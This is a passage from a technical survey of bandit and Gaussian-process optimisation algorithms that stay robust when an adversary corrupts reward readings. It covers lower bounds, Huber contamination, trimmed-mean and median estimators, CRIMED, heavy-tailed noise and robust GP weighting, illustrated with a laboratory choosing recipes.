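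Now suppose that A is really better by Δ, and that the adversary makes it look worse by Δ until round n and then stops. The readings between rounds n and 3n are uncorrupted, but the learner takes only a few of A. With constant probability these few look like readings of a poor recipe, and the learner stays with B almost the whole time. Measured by observed rewards, it gains at most about Δn over A before round n and loses about 2Δn between rounds n and 3n. It can't recover the difference later, because A remains better. The adversary altered at most n rewards, so the net loss is of order C∞ if Δ is fixed.

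The average observed regret over many runs can be lower, as the √C∞ term for Tsallis-INF shows. With linear rewards, the size of the square-root term depends on more than how hard the clean problem is. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, measure that difficulty by c*, the lowest regret at which a learner can collect enough information to tell the best action from the others. If some action is very informative, c* can be far below 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, but corruption may then add more than √(c*C∞).

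Zhao and Tan rule out a corruption term that depends only on C∞ and c*, using problems in which c* stays roughly constant while Δ can be arbitrarily small. For large enough corruption budgets and long enough runs, every learner can suffer regret of order √(C∞/Δ), or √T if that is smaller. With C∞ = 10,000 and Δ = 0.01, the corruption term is 1,000, compared with 100 if it depended only on C∞ and c*. They also construct a problem with infinitely many actions in which no learner can guarantee regret of order log T + √C∞. In that problem, regret is at least of order C∞^(2/3) when C∞ is about √T.

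### Continuous ranges of actions

In a Lipschitz bandit, the learner chooses from a continuous range, such as all temperatures between 20 and 40°C, and knows only that the mean reward can't change faster than some fixed rate. The range contains far more than d unrelated options, because a good temperature may lie on a narrow peak that tests at other temperatures don't detect.

Suppose the yield is flat except for one peak of height r and width about r, on a range scaled to length 1. There are about 1/r places where the peak could be, or r^(−z) in z dimensions. A strong adversary spends r to flatten the peak each time the laboratory tests it, so it can hide the peak for C/r tests. The laboratory would need about C/r tests at every possible place. The adversary does the most damage when this search takes the whole run, which happens when r is about (C/T)^(1/(z+1)). The laboratory then loses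 about r in nearly every test, for a total of order

C^(1/(z+1)) · T^(z/(z+1))

*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) proves that no learner can avoid a loss of this order, even if it is given C. Here z is the zooming dimension. Covering the nearly best settings takes more regions as the regions shrink, and z measures how quickly that number grows. For a smooth function with a single rounded peak, z is half the ordinary dimension.

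Because C is raised to a power smaller than 1, a small amount of corruption has a disproportionate effect. Corruption that averages 0.001 per test can add about 0.03 per test to the regret when z is 1, and 0.1 when z is 2. When C is very small, this effect is smaller than the clean regret, which is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)). With z = 1 and a million tests, the clean regret is about 10,000, and the corruption term exceeds it once C is above 100.

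A similar power appears when the learner sees a context and each arm's reward varies smoothly with it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider policies that may favour one arm over another only if its expected reward is higher. The loss from corruption depends on the smoothness β, the number of context variables d, and a margin exponent α, which is larger when fewer contexts produce near-ties between arms. The loss is of order C if αβ is at least d, and of order C^(β(1+α)/(β+d)) · T^((d−αβ)/(β+d)) otherwise. With β = 2, α = 1, T = 1,000,000 rounds and a corruption budget of C = 1,000, the loss is about 1,000 for two context variables and 10,000 for four.

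Zhang and Wang also show that regret can fail to measure some of the harm from corruption. When two arms are nearly tied, a corruption budget that is constant up to logarithmic factors can make a policy unfairly favour one of them in a constant share of all rounds, without changing the order of its regret.

### Learning without the budget

The simplest approach is to guess a ceiling for C and use it in an algorithm that needs to know C. Liu and colleagues describe using √T as the ceiling. The uncertainty-weighted method has regret of order d√T + dC, so this choice at most doubles the clean rate, from 20,000 to 40,000 for 20 ingredients and a million tests. If the true budget exceeds 1,000, the guarantee no longer applies. A ceiling of 10,000 would offer more protection but raise the bound to 220,000 even on clean data. The √T ceiling is also a poor choice for a laboratory that hopes for logarithmic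 regret, because with ten separate recipes it adds 10,000 to a clean rate of about 1,240.

Bogunovic and colleagues' robust phased elimination instead starts with a large allowance for corruption and, after a while, halves it in each epoch. Once the allowance falls below C, the adversary can eliminate the best action. But by then an epoch has many tests, m, and an action that displaces the best one can be worse by at most order C/m, ignoring factors in d. The schedule of allowances ensures that at most about mC tests remain, so the additional loss is of order C². This is the least that the impossibility result allows when C is near √T.

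They left open whether the extra loss was necessary for budgets between about T^(1/4) and √T. It isn't, ignoring logarithms and factors in d, because a fixed ceiling of √T keeps regret at order √T throughout that range. The theorem for the falling ceiling also has such large constants that, for 20 ingredients and a million tests, it covers budgets only up to about 0.05, less than the effect of one badly wrong reading.

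Multi-layer elimination does not require a guess at the corruption budget, but it protects only against weak adversaries, and corruption multiplies its clean regret. Lykouris and colleagues sketch a variant that limits this effect. The designer picks an exponent a below ½ and replaces the slowest layers with an algorithm that also handles fully adversarial rewards. Up to logarithms, expected observed regret is then of order C∞ for budgets up to T^a and at most of order T^(1/2+a) for larger ones. With a = ¼ and T = 1,000,000 tests, the second bound applies to budgets above about 32 and is about 31,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

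Model selection treats each possible budget as a candidate and uses the data to choose between them. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) gave a general way to convert an algorithm that requires C∞ as an input into one that doesn't, according to Liu and colleagues. If the original regret bound is a multiple of √T plus a multiple of C∞, the conversion multiplies the whole bound by log T. For randomised elimination with 20 ingredients, a million tests and C∞ = 1,000, this raises the bound from about 24,500 to 338,000, ignoring other constants. Jin and colleagues (2024) extended the method to adversarial rewards.

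No such conversion can work in general against a strong adversary. Kang and colleagues still use model selection in that setting, but accept a bound that worsens faster. One algorithm searches for the best setting under a given ceiling, while a master algorithm treats the possible ceilings as arms and learns which one yields the most reward. The table compares two master algorithms, CORRAL and EXP3.P, with their method for a known budget (Robust Zooming) and their layered method for weak adversaries. It gives the bounds for one dimension, z = 1 and a million tests, omitting constants and logarithms.

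| Method | Adversary | Knows the budget? | No corruption | Budget of 100 | Budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Zooming | Strong | Yes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Layered elimination | Weak | No | 10,000 | 56,000 | 225,000 |
| CORRAL as master | Strong | No | 10,000 | 110,000 | Over 1 million |
| EXP3.P as master | Strong | No | 32,000 | 178,000 | 713,000 |

With CORRAL, the bound is better on clean data but becomes useless at a budget of about 10,000. With EXP3.P, the bound is three times higher on clean data but remains useful up to a budget of about 32,000. Both bounds reach order T when the budget is of the same order as the method's own clean regret, the point at which Kang and colleagues prove that any such learner must fail. The bound for layered elimination doesn't reach order T until the budget is also of order T.

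### Tolerable budgets

For two recipes with a gap of Δ = 0.1, the table below shows how large the corruption budget can be before regret must grow in proportion to T. If the adversary is weak or the laboratory knows the budget, the limit is ΔT, which is enough to hide the gap in every test. If the adversary is strong and the laboratory does not know the budget, the limit is twice the clean regret. The figures omit the constants and logarithms in the clean regret and in the upper bounds of particular algorithms.

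| Adversary | Knows the budget? | Clean regret | Order of the limit | 1 million tests | 100 million tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes or no | log T/Δ | ΔT | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Strong | Yes | log T/Δ + C | ΔT | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Strong | No | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 20,000 | 431,000 |
| Strong | No | √T | √T | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Strong | No | log T/Δ | log T/Δ | 276 | 368 |

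## When a fixed fraction of rewards is corrupted

If a sensor fails in one test out of ten, the corruption budget C grows in proportion to the number of tests T. A regret bound with a term of order C then doesn't guarantee that the average regret per test will approach zero, however many tests the laboratory runs. For such faults, it makes more sense to assume a limit on the fraction of false readings than on their total size.

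The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model in 1964. Under Huber contamination, each reading is correct with probability 1 − η and otherwise comes from an arbitrary distribution H. If P is the distribution of correct readings for a recipe, the laboratory sees draws from

(1 − η)P + ηH

H can differ between recipes and from test to test, and a false reading can be any size. An η of 0.1 is realistic when the readings are people's answers. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) cites research that found 1% to 30% of survey responses to be careless, most often 8% to 12%.

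### Why more data doesn't remove the error

One false reading of a million ruins an average, but it moves a median very little. Suppose correct readings follow a normal distribution, η is 0.1, and the supplier places every false reading above all the correct ones. Half of all readings lie below the observed median, and all of these are correct. Since correct readings make up 90% of the total, the median has 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of the correct readings below it. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. For any η, the largest shift in standard deviations is

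b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Ten thousand tests reduce the random error in the median to about 0.013 standard deviations, but the shift of 0.14 remains. Switching to another estimator doesn't help. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) cites a classical result that, for symmetric distributions with a single peak, the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any estimator that rises by a given amount whenever every reading rises by that amount.

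With two recipes, the supplier can move the medians towards each other and hide a gap of 2b, or 0.28 standard deviations. It can even make the full distributions of readings identical, so that no number of tests can tell the recipes apart. Each recipe's correct readings follow a bell curve, and the outline formed by the higher of the two curves at each point has area 2Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap in standard deviations. When Δ is 0.28, 90% of this area is 1, so multiplying the outline's height by 0.9 gives a probability distribution that contains 90% of each bell curve. The supplier makes up the other 10% with high readings for the worse recipe and low readings for the better one.

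Suppose yields have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the two recipes average 0.600 and 0.575, so the gap is 0.25 standard deviations. As with the two laboratories whose readings were identical, any algorithm can lose at least half the gap per test on average, which adds up to 12,500 units over a million tests. Here the supplier's corruption budget grows with the number of tests, T, so regret grows in proportion to T.

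| η | Largest shift of the median (standard deviations) | Largest gap that contamination can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 4.12 |

When η = ½, contamination can hide any gap between two recipes. If the supplier replaces half the readings of recipe A with typical readings of B, and half the readings of B with typical readings of A, both recipes give the same even mixture of readings. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of contaminated readings at which it fails completely, and no estimator can have a breakdown point above ½ in this problem.

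### Random and chosen false readings

In Huber's model, the supplier can replace only a random subset of the readings. An adversary who chooses which readings to replace can do more damage. Suppose a recipe passes half of its tests. If a random 10% of results are replaced, the apparent success rate can rise to at most 55%, because half of the replaced results were already successes. An adversary who sees the results first can replace only failures and raise the rate to 60%. With normally distributed readings, this adversary can shift the median by 0.25 standard deviations instead of 0.14, and hide a gap of 0.51 between two recipes instead of 0.28.

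Niss and Tewari allow an adversary of this kind, who also knows all past and future rewards. At every point in the run, however, at most a fraction η of each arm's readings so far may be false. If η is 0.1, the first nine readings of every recipe must be correct. This rules out the early attacks that mislead standard algorithms with little corruption.

### UCB with medians and trimmed means

The simplest way to make UCB robust is to replace its averages with a more robust estimate. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) uses the median. According to Niss and Tewari, the method's guarantee covers normally distributed rewards and requires false readings to be limited in size, though the learner doesn't need to know the limit.

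Niss and Tewari removed this limit and covered all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. One of their estimators is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest fraction α and the lowest fraction α of an arm's readings and averages the rest. If α is at least η, any false reading that remains lies within the range of the correct ones. Their other estimator, the shorth mean, averages the readings in the shortest interval that contains a fraction 1 − α of them. It takes longer to compute but may do better when the false readings are only moderately extreme and all lie on one side.

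With high probability, the trimmed mean of n readings at round t is within

σ/(1 − 2α) · (√(4 log t/n) + 4α√(6 log t))

of the true mean, where σ measures the noise. The first term shrinks as the laboratory repeats the test, but the second doesn't depend on n. The algorithm, crUCB, uses only the first term as its allowance, because the second would add the same amount to every arm's score.

Its regret has the same order as UCB1's on clean data if α is at least η and at most Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T))), where Δ is the smallest gap. This condition is strict, since for a gap of σ and 1,000 rounds, α can't exceed about 0.9%. If readings are normal with standard deviation σ, an adversary who chooses 1% of them can hide only gaps up to 0.05σ, so the theorem excludes many problems that a learner could solve. For any α from η up to ¼, Niss and Tewari also give a bound with an extra term of order σTα/(1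 − 4α), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The crUCB simulations used far more contamination than the main theorem permits. Five actions received ratings from 0 to 10, with a mean of 9 for the best action and 8 for the others. In each of 1,000 rounds, the adversary replaced the rating with probability 0.05 or 0.10 to favour the worse actions. Averaged over ten trials, contamination only slightly affected both versions of crUCB, while the regret of Tsallis-INF rose with it. UCB with medians did about as well as crUCB. Setting α too high caused little extra regret, even on clean data, but overestimating σ could cause much more.

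When the adversary instead put all its corrupted rewards at the start, every algorithm did badly. This attack violates the assumption that the fraction of corrupted rewards is limited at every point in the run. Niss and Tewari left out BARBAR because its first epoch would have taken up all 1,000 rounds. They also note that their simulated adversary was much simpler than the one in their theory.

### The lower bound and CRIMED

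Agrawal and colleagues worked out how many tests a learner needs when the gap is large enough to detect. On clean data, this number depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an average reading gives for one distribution over another. For normal readings whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, the divergence is Δ²/2. Lai and Robbins' lower bound on the number of tests of the worse arm is about log T divided by the divergence, which here is 2 log T/Δ².

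Under contamination, the adversary chooses false readings that make this divergence as small as possible. It does best by adding them where a correct reading would be most informative, which limits the evidence any single reading can provide. With η at 0.1 and a gap of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio between the two means is unbounded for clean readings but capped at about 1.9 under contamination. The lower bound is still log T divided by the divergence, which is now smaller.

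The table gives the leading term of this bound for a million tests. The theorem applies as T grows without limit, so the figures are approximate.

| Gap in standard deviations | Tests of the worse arm, clean data | Tests of the worse arm, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 440 | No logarithmic rate possible |
| 0.30 | 310 | 127,000 |
| 0.50 | 110 | 1,050 |
| 1.00 | 28 | 98 |

When the gap is just above the limit of 0.28, regret is logarithmic in theory, but in a laboratory it would be hard to tell from linear regret. At a gap of 0.3, the algorithm needs about 400 times as many tests of the worse recipe as it does on clean data, compared with 3.6 times as many at a gap of 1.

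CRIMED matches this lower bound as T grows, for normal rewards with a known variance and gaps above 2b. It first plays every arm a set number of times. It then computes each arm's median and adds 2b, the most that corruption could have hidden, to the difference between that median and the highest one. It treats the result as the arm's true gap. Each arm's index is its number of plays times the divergence for that gap, plus the logarithm of its number of plays. CRIMED plays the arm with the lowest index. Each play of a bad arm raises its index by roughly the divergence, while the index of the arm with the highest median is only the logarithm of its own plays, at most log T. The number of times CRIMED plays the bad arm is therefore about log T divided by the divergence.

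The learner has to know an upper bound on η that is strictly below ½, though not η itself. For any gap, some contamination rate below ½ can hide it, so a laboratory without such a bound can never rule out that its worst-looking recipe is the best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without the bound, a learner can't achieve logarithmic regret or construct useful confidence intervals that stay valid throughout the run. The second result settled an open question in statistics. Setting the bound too high weakens the guarantee. If η is 0.1 but the laboratory sets the bound at 0.2, the guarantee covers only gaps above 0.64 standard deviations, rather than all gaps above 0.28.

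The simulations had three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1% contamination. Each ran for 10,000 rounds and was repeated 100 times. In one setting, false readings were centred on 10 for the two worse arms and on −20 for the best, which reduced the best arm's average to 0.79 and raised the runner-up's to 0.99. The regret of an algorithm that used averages grew linearly, while CRIMED's grew logarithmically and was lower than that of RobustUCB, an earlier algorithm by Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022). The results were similar when the false readings came from a distribution with very heavy tails. A version of CRIMED without the long initial phase did even better, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect that only their proof needs that phase.

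The simulations show that the median copes with enormous outliers. But the smallest gap in these problems was 0.1, and 1% contamination can hide a gap of at most 0.013, so they don't test CRIMED close to that limit.

### Contexts

When the learner sees a context before each choice, it matters even more whether the adversary can choose which readings to falsify. Suppose the laboratory receives high-sulphur molasses on 1% of mornings. A supplier who can choose which 1% of readings to falsify can falsify every reading from those mornings, and the laboratory will never learn which recipe suits high-sulphur molasses. If the false readings are chosen at random, only about 1% of the high-sulphur readings are false.

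Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, prove that linear regression is impossible in the first case and give an algorithm for the second. Contexts can be rare, and an adversary can choose them in response to the learner's earlier actions. The adversary also sees the chosen action before it sets a false reward, but a coin flip decides whether it can do so. For K actions and any fixed η below ½, clean regret is at most of order

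σηT√(K log(1/η))

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. With ten recipes, a noise level of 0.1 and 1% contamination, this is about 0.007 per test, or 7,000 units over a million tests, ignoring constants.

The main term depends on the noise σ but not on R, the range of the average rewards. This is useful when repeated tests of the same recipe agree closely but average results differ widely between recipes. The algorithm alternates between fitting a weighted least-squares model and reweighting the readings, while keeping enough weight in every direction of the feature space. A known reduction then turns the predictions into a rule for choosing actions.

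Many of the more familiar robust regression methods minimise a convex loss, such as the sum of absolute errors or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem on which every such method has a squared prediction error of at least order η³Rσ. Their own method's error approaches order η²σ² log(1/η) as data accumulate. If η is 0.1 and R is 1,000 times σ, the second figure is about 40 times smaller, ignoring constants.

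### Choosing one arm at the end

Sometimes the laboratory doesn't sell what it makes during testing and only wants to choose a good recipe in as few tests as possible. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, studied this problem and measured an arm's quality by its median reward. Their strongest adversary, which they call malicious, knows the history and the current action and reward, while their weakest knows none of these. Their learner eliminates arms as evidence accumulates.

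Contamination limits how well elimination can distinguish between recipes. Suppose readings are normally distributed and a random 10% of them are false. Two recipes whose true medians differ by 0.5 standard deviations may then have observed medians only 0.22 standard deviations apart, so the laboratory has to test until it can detect that smaller difference. If the true difference is below 0.28 standard deviations, the laboratory can't be sure of finding the best recipe, but it can still find one within 0.28 standard deviations of the best.

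Mukherjee, Tajer and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, look for the arm with the highest mean instead. Like Agrawal and colleagues, they assume only an upper bound on the contamination rate. The arm with the highest mean may not be the one with the highest median. Suppose one recipe yields 0.70 in nine cultures out of ten and fails completely in the tenth, while another always yields 0.65. The first has the higher median but the lower mean, 0.63. If up to 10% of readings may be false, nobody can tell from the readings alone whether the failures are real. Agrawal and colleagues leave skewed rewards of this kind as an open problem.

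### Heavy-tailed noise

Extreme readings can also be genuine. Financial returns and network delays often have heavy tails, meaning that very large values occur much more often than under a normal distribution. These values are part of the quantity the learner is meant to maximise, so it can't discard a fixed share of them. But it can cut off extreme values at a threshold that rises as data accumulate, and the resulting error then disappears. A learner facing contamination can't relax its trimming in this way, because the share of false readings never falls.

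The usual assumption is that the mean of the absolute reward raised to the power p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2. Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, report that the best worst-case regret for K separate arms over T rounds is of order K^(1−1/p)·T^(1/p). Ignoring constants, this is about 3,200 for ten arms and a million rounds when p is 2, and 21,500 when p is 1.5. Regret for a fixed problem still grows logarithmically with T, whatever the size of the gap between the arms' mean rewards. For linear rewards in d dimensions, Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove upper and lower regret bounds that both grow as T^(1/p). At p = 1.5, the upper bound grows as d^(5/6) and the lower bound as d^(2/3), so the best dependence on d is still unknown.

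The name "Huber" can cause confusion here because the Huber loss is a common remedy for heavy tails. *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits: Huber Regression with One-Pass Update* (2025) uses it this way, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) adapts it to handle adversarial corruption as well. Neither result contradicts the lower bound of Chen and colleagues, which applies when a constant fraction of the observed rewards is arbitrary.

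Contamination does more damage when both problems occur together. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner whose actions also affect the situations it faces later. It uses a trimmed mean and assumes only that the clean rewards have a finite variance. After M readings, the error is at most of order σ(√η + √(log(1/δ)/M)), where δ is the probability that this bound fails. At 1% contamination, the part of the error that more readings can't reduce is about 0.1σ, compared with 0.013σ for the median of normal readings.

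The difference comes from rare, extreme readings that are correct. If 1% of correct readings lie about ten standard deviations above the rest, they raise the mean by about 0.1 standard deviations, and a learner designed for 1% false readings can't distinguish them from corruption. A normal distribution rules out such values, so the learner can safely ignore them. The later algorithm in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also uses a trimmed mean and still needs the contamination probability as an input.

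## Bayesian optimisation with corrupted measurements

A Gaussian process (GP) uses each measurement to predict the yields of similar recipes, so a false reading distorts those predictions too. Suppose the GP assumes a prior variance of 1 for every recipe, a noise variance λ of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between two similar recipes. The laboratory tests the first recipe once and gets a reading that is 0.5 too low. The error lowers the predicted yield by 0.25 for that recipe and by 0.2 for its untested neighbour. If the laboratory had already tested the first recipe 99 times, the same error would lower its predicted yield by only about 0.005.

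In general, an error of c in a reading of recipe x′ shifts the prediction for recipe x by c/λ times the posterior covariance between the two. This covariance is at most the product of their posterior standard deviations, and once the laboratory has tested x′, its standard deviation is at most √λ. Adding up all the false readings gives

|μ̃ₜ(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ C·σₜ(x)/√λ

where μ̃ₜ is the posterior mean with the false readings and μₜ is what it would have been without them. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove this bound and use it to widen GP-UCB's allowance from √βₜ·σₜ₋₁(x) to (√βₜ + C/√λ)·σₜ₋₁(x). A larger λ makes the predictions less sensitive to false readings, but the GP also learns more slowly from correct ones.

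The wider confidence bounds add regret of order C√(Tγ_T), by the usual argument for GP-UCB. The factor multiplying the corruption budget C grows with T because the learner adds the full C/√λ in every round, even after thousands of correct readings have reduced the influence of the false ones.

Without the wider bounds, a small corruption budget can mislead GP-UCB. In one example, the adversary has a total budget of 3.5 and lowers readings near the highest peak by a third of the peak's height. GP-UCB soon stops testing near that peak and uses the rest of its 50 tests around a lower one. The version with wider bounds keeps the highest peak as a candidate and finds it after the adversary's budget runs out.

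### A fast learner and a slow one

Widening the bounds increases a laboratory's regret even if nobody tampers with its readings. Fast-Slow GP-UCB, also from the 2020 paper, is for a laboratory that knows how large an attack would be but not whether there will be one. It adapts the fast and slow learners of Lykouris and colleagues, giving each its own GP. It also widens the slow learner's bounds by a fixed amount to cover the small amount of corruption that reaches that learner.

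With separate recipes, the slow learner could eliminate a bad recipe for the fast learner too. A GP covers a continuous range of recipes, so the fast learner instead scores each recipe by the lower of the two learners' upper confidence bounds and tests the recipe with the highest score. It therefore never tests a recipe that the slow learner has ruled out. If the fast learner's upper bound for some recipe falls below the slow learner's lower bound, which is very unlikely on clean data, the laboratory concludes that it is under attack and switches permanently to the method with wider bounds.

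The slow learner also has to rule out bad recipes quickly enough, and an ordinary UCB rule may not do this. A bad recipe's upper bound could stay just below the best recipe's score, so the learner would never test that recipe again and the recipe's bounds would stay wide. Bogunovic and colleagues solve this by doubling the width of the bounds when the slow learner chooses a recipe to test, but using the normal width when it rules recipes out. If a recipe's doubled upper bound is too low for the learner to choose it, its normal upper bound is low enough to rule it out.

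On clean data, the regret is within a constant factor of GP-UCB's usual bound, γ_T√T. On corrupted data, it is at most of order C∞ log T times that bound. A version with about log₂ T layers doesn't need to know the corruption budget. Its theorem gives the same rate, but the proof supports a better one, which multiplies the clean regret by √(C∞ log T) and adds a term of order C∞ log T. The 2020 paper left open whether corruption has to multiply the clean regret.

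### Few recipes, many repeats

If the learner knows C, the total amount of corruption, then C doesn't have to multiply the regret the learner would have without corruption, even against a strong adversary. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) separates the two terms by testing a small number of recipes many times each, so that the many correct readings of a recipe dilute the false ones.

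The algorithm, Robust GP Phased Elimination, works in epochs that roughly double in length. It plans each epoch before taking any readings, which is possible because a GP's posterior variance depends only on which recipes the laboratory tests. The plan starts with the surviving recipe that has the highest posterior standard deviation. It keeps adding tests of that recipe until the determinant of I + K/λ has grown by a constant factor, where K holds the covariances among the planned tests. The algorithm then recalculates the standard deviations and moves on to another recipe, whereas an ordinary design would do this after each planned test.

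The logarithm of this determinant is at most 2γ_T, so if the factor is 2, the plan contains at most about 3γ_T different recipes. For γ_T = 52, that is at most about 150 recipes, however many are on the list. Each recipe in the plan gets at least about 1/(3γ_T) of the epoch's planned length.

After the tests, the algorithm averages the readings of each recipe and fits the GP to these averages. The averaging doesn't change the fitted mean, because a GP already gives equal weight to all readings of the same recipe. The protection comes from the repeats. In an epoch of u tests, each recipe gets at least about u/γ_T readings, so the adversary can move its average by at most about Cγ_T/u. Allowing for the way the GP passes these errors on to other recipes, the learner widens its bounds by order Cγ_T/√u posterior standard deviations. After the epoch, the standard deviation of every surviving recipe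 is at most of order √(γ_T/u), so corruption can change a prediction by at most order

C·γ_T^(3/2)/u

Errors of this size add regret of order C·γ_T^(3/2) in every epoch, regardless of the epoch's length. The same holds for robust phased elimination with linear rewards, with d in place of γ_T.

Planning each epoch's recipes in advance also lowers the regret without corruption, because the choice of recipes doesn't depend on the noise in that epoch's readings and narrower confidence bounds are therefore valid. Up to logarithms, the total regret is of order √(Tγ_T) + C·γ_T^(3/2), compared with γ_T√T + C√(Tγ_T) for GP-UCB with wider bounds.

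The new corruption term is smaller whenever γ_T is below √T, and whether it is depends on how smooth the reward function is. The table gives the extra regret per unit of corruption for a million tests, ignoring constants. It takes γ_T to be of order (log T)^d for the squared exponential kernel and T^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel. The Matérn bound is tighter than the one by Srinivas and colleagues.

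| Kernel, two dimensions | γ_T | Wider bounds, √(Tγ_T) | Phased elimination, γ_T^(3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 191 | 13,800 | 2,600 |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | 52 | 7,200 | 370 |
| Matérn, ν = 0.5 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the squared exponential kernel and a budget of 100, the older corruption term is about 1.4 million and the newer one is about 260,000. The older term is more than the laboratory could lose if yields lie between 0 and 1. The squared exponential kernel describes smoother functions than either Matérn kernel, but its γ_T falls below that of the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 only in much longer runs.

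For the rough kernel, with ν = 0.5, the older bound's corruption term is smaller, but the bound is uninformative for the laboratory because its clean term, γ_T√T, is 10 million. In general, the older corruption term is smaller only when ν is below d/2, and in all those cases the older clean term grows faster than T.

Bogunovic and colleagues compare their rates with lower bounds by Cai and Scarlett (2021). For the squared exponential kernel, the corruption terms differ only in the power of log T. For the Matérn kernel, the lower bound is of order C^(ν/(d+ν))·T^(d/(d+ν)), the same form as the bound for Lipschitz bandits, where the adversary hides a narrow peak. With ν = 2.5, two dimensions and a corruption budget of 100, the lower bound is about 6,000 and the upper bound's corruption term is about 37,000, so it may be possible to narrow the gap.

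Weaker adversaries allow much better results. Kirschner and Krause (2021) study corruption that can change every round but can't depend on the chosen action, like a scale whose error in a given round is the same for every flask. Their algorithm compares actions instead of relying on individual readings. If each round's error is bounded, regret grows more slowly than T even when the total corruption is proportional to T.

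### Tests under five attacks

Two of the five attacks in the 2022 paper's experiments come from Han and Scarlett, who studied how to steer a GP learner into a chosen region. Their clipping attack lowers readings outside the region wherever the true value is too high, so that the best-looking point is inside the region. The attacker needs to know the reward function. Their aggressive subtraction attack takes a fixed amount off every reading outside the region. The attacker only needs to know an amount large enough to make the region look best, but uses up the budget faster. Of the other three attacks, one lowered readings of the top three remaining actions, one did the same for the top five, and one reversed the sign of rewards.

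The learners faced two problems with 100 actions each: a two-dimensional function drawn from a GP, and a simulated robot that had to push an object to a target. Each run had 50,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 50 or 100, so the average corruption was at most 0.002 per round. On the first problem, GP-UCB's regret grew linearly under every attack except the sign reversal. On the robot problem, it grew linearly only when the attack lowered the top three or five actions, so whether Han and Scarlett's attacks succeed can depend on the function.

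Robust GP Phased Elimination and GP-UCB with wider bounds both withstood all five attacks. GP-UCB with wider bounds generally had lower regret, despite its weaker guarantee. Its analysis may be too pessimistic, or the constants in Robust GP Phased Elimination may be too large. Both methods used corruption allowances at most a tenth of their theoretical size, which was too conservative.

Delaying the attack until the learner had ruled out an action made little difference, but in two trials phased elimination settled permanently on a slightly worse action. The experiments also run longer than is usual for Bayesian optimisation. A laboratory that can run only 100 cultures can't test every planned recipe hundreds of times.

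### False readings of any size

If a sensor records a yield of 0.7 as 7,000, that single error uses up nearly 7,000 of the corruption budget. Ezzerg and colleagues therefore limit the number of false readings, T_c, and let a strong adversary choose their size. Taking the median can handle such readings when the laboratory tests the same recipe repeatedly, but Bayesian optimisation often tests a recipe only once, so the learner has to compare each reading with a prediction instead.

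Their method replaces the ordinary GP with a robust conjugate Gaussian process, which gives less weight to surprising readings but still has exact formulas for its mean and variance. A reading y of recipe x gets the relative weight

w = 1 if |y − g(x)| ≤ L

w = 1/√(1 + (|y − g(x)| − L)²/s²) otherwise

where g(x) is the centre, or expected reading, L is the half-width of a plateau around it, and s sets how quickly the weight falls outside the plateau. The GP then treats the reading as if its noise variance were σ²/w² instead of σ². The full formula also makes a small correction to the reading, which is zero on the plateau and shrinks towards zero for extreme values.

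Suppose the prior and noise variances are both 1, the centre is 0, L is 1.96 and s is 1. If the first reading of a recipe is 25, an ordinary GP predicts 12.5 for that recipe. The robust GP gives the reading a weight of about 1/23, which raises its noise variance to 532, and predicts about 0.05. For a reading of 1,000, the two predictions are 500 and 0.001, so beyond a certain point a larger false reading distorts the robust GP's prediction less.

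These weights depend on the reading itself, unlike those of He and colleagues for linear bandits. An adversary therefore gains by making a false reading look plausible, because readings on the plateau get full weight. But the width of the plateau limits the size of such an error. If all the correct readings also lie on the plateau, T_c false readings can shift a prediction by at most order √T_c posterior standard deviations, where the standard deviation is calculated from the correct readings alone.

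The learner can't calculate that standard deviation because it doesn't know which readings are correct. It uses the standard deviation from all the readings, which may be too small, and multiplies it by a safety factor

Ψ = √(1 + q + q²), with q = T_c·κ/σ²

where κ is the largest prior variance of any recipe. If κ equals σ², the factor is about 3.6 for three false readings and 10.5 for ten.

### Fixed and adaptive centres

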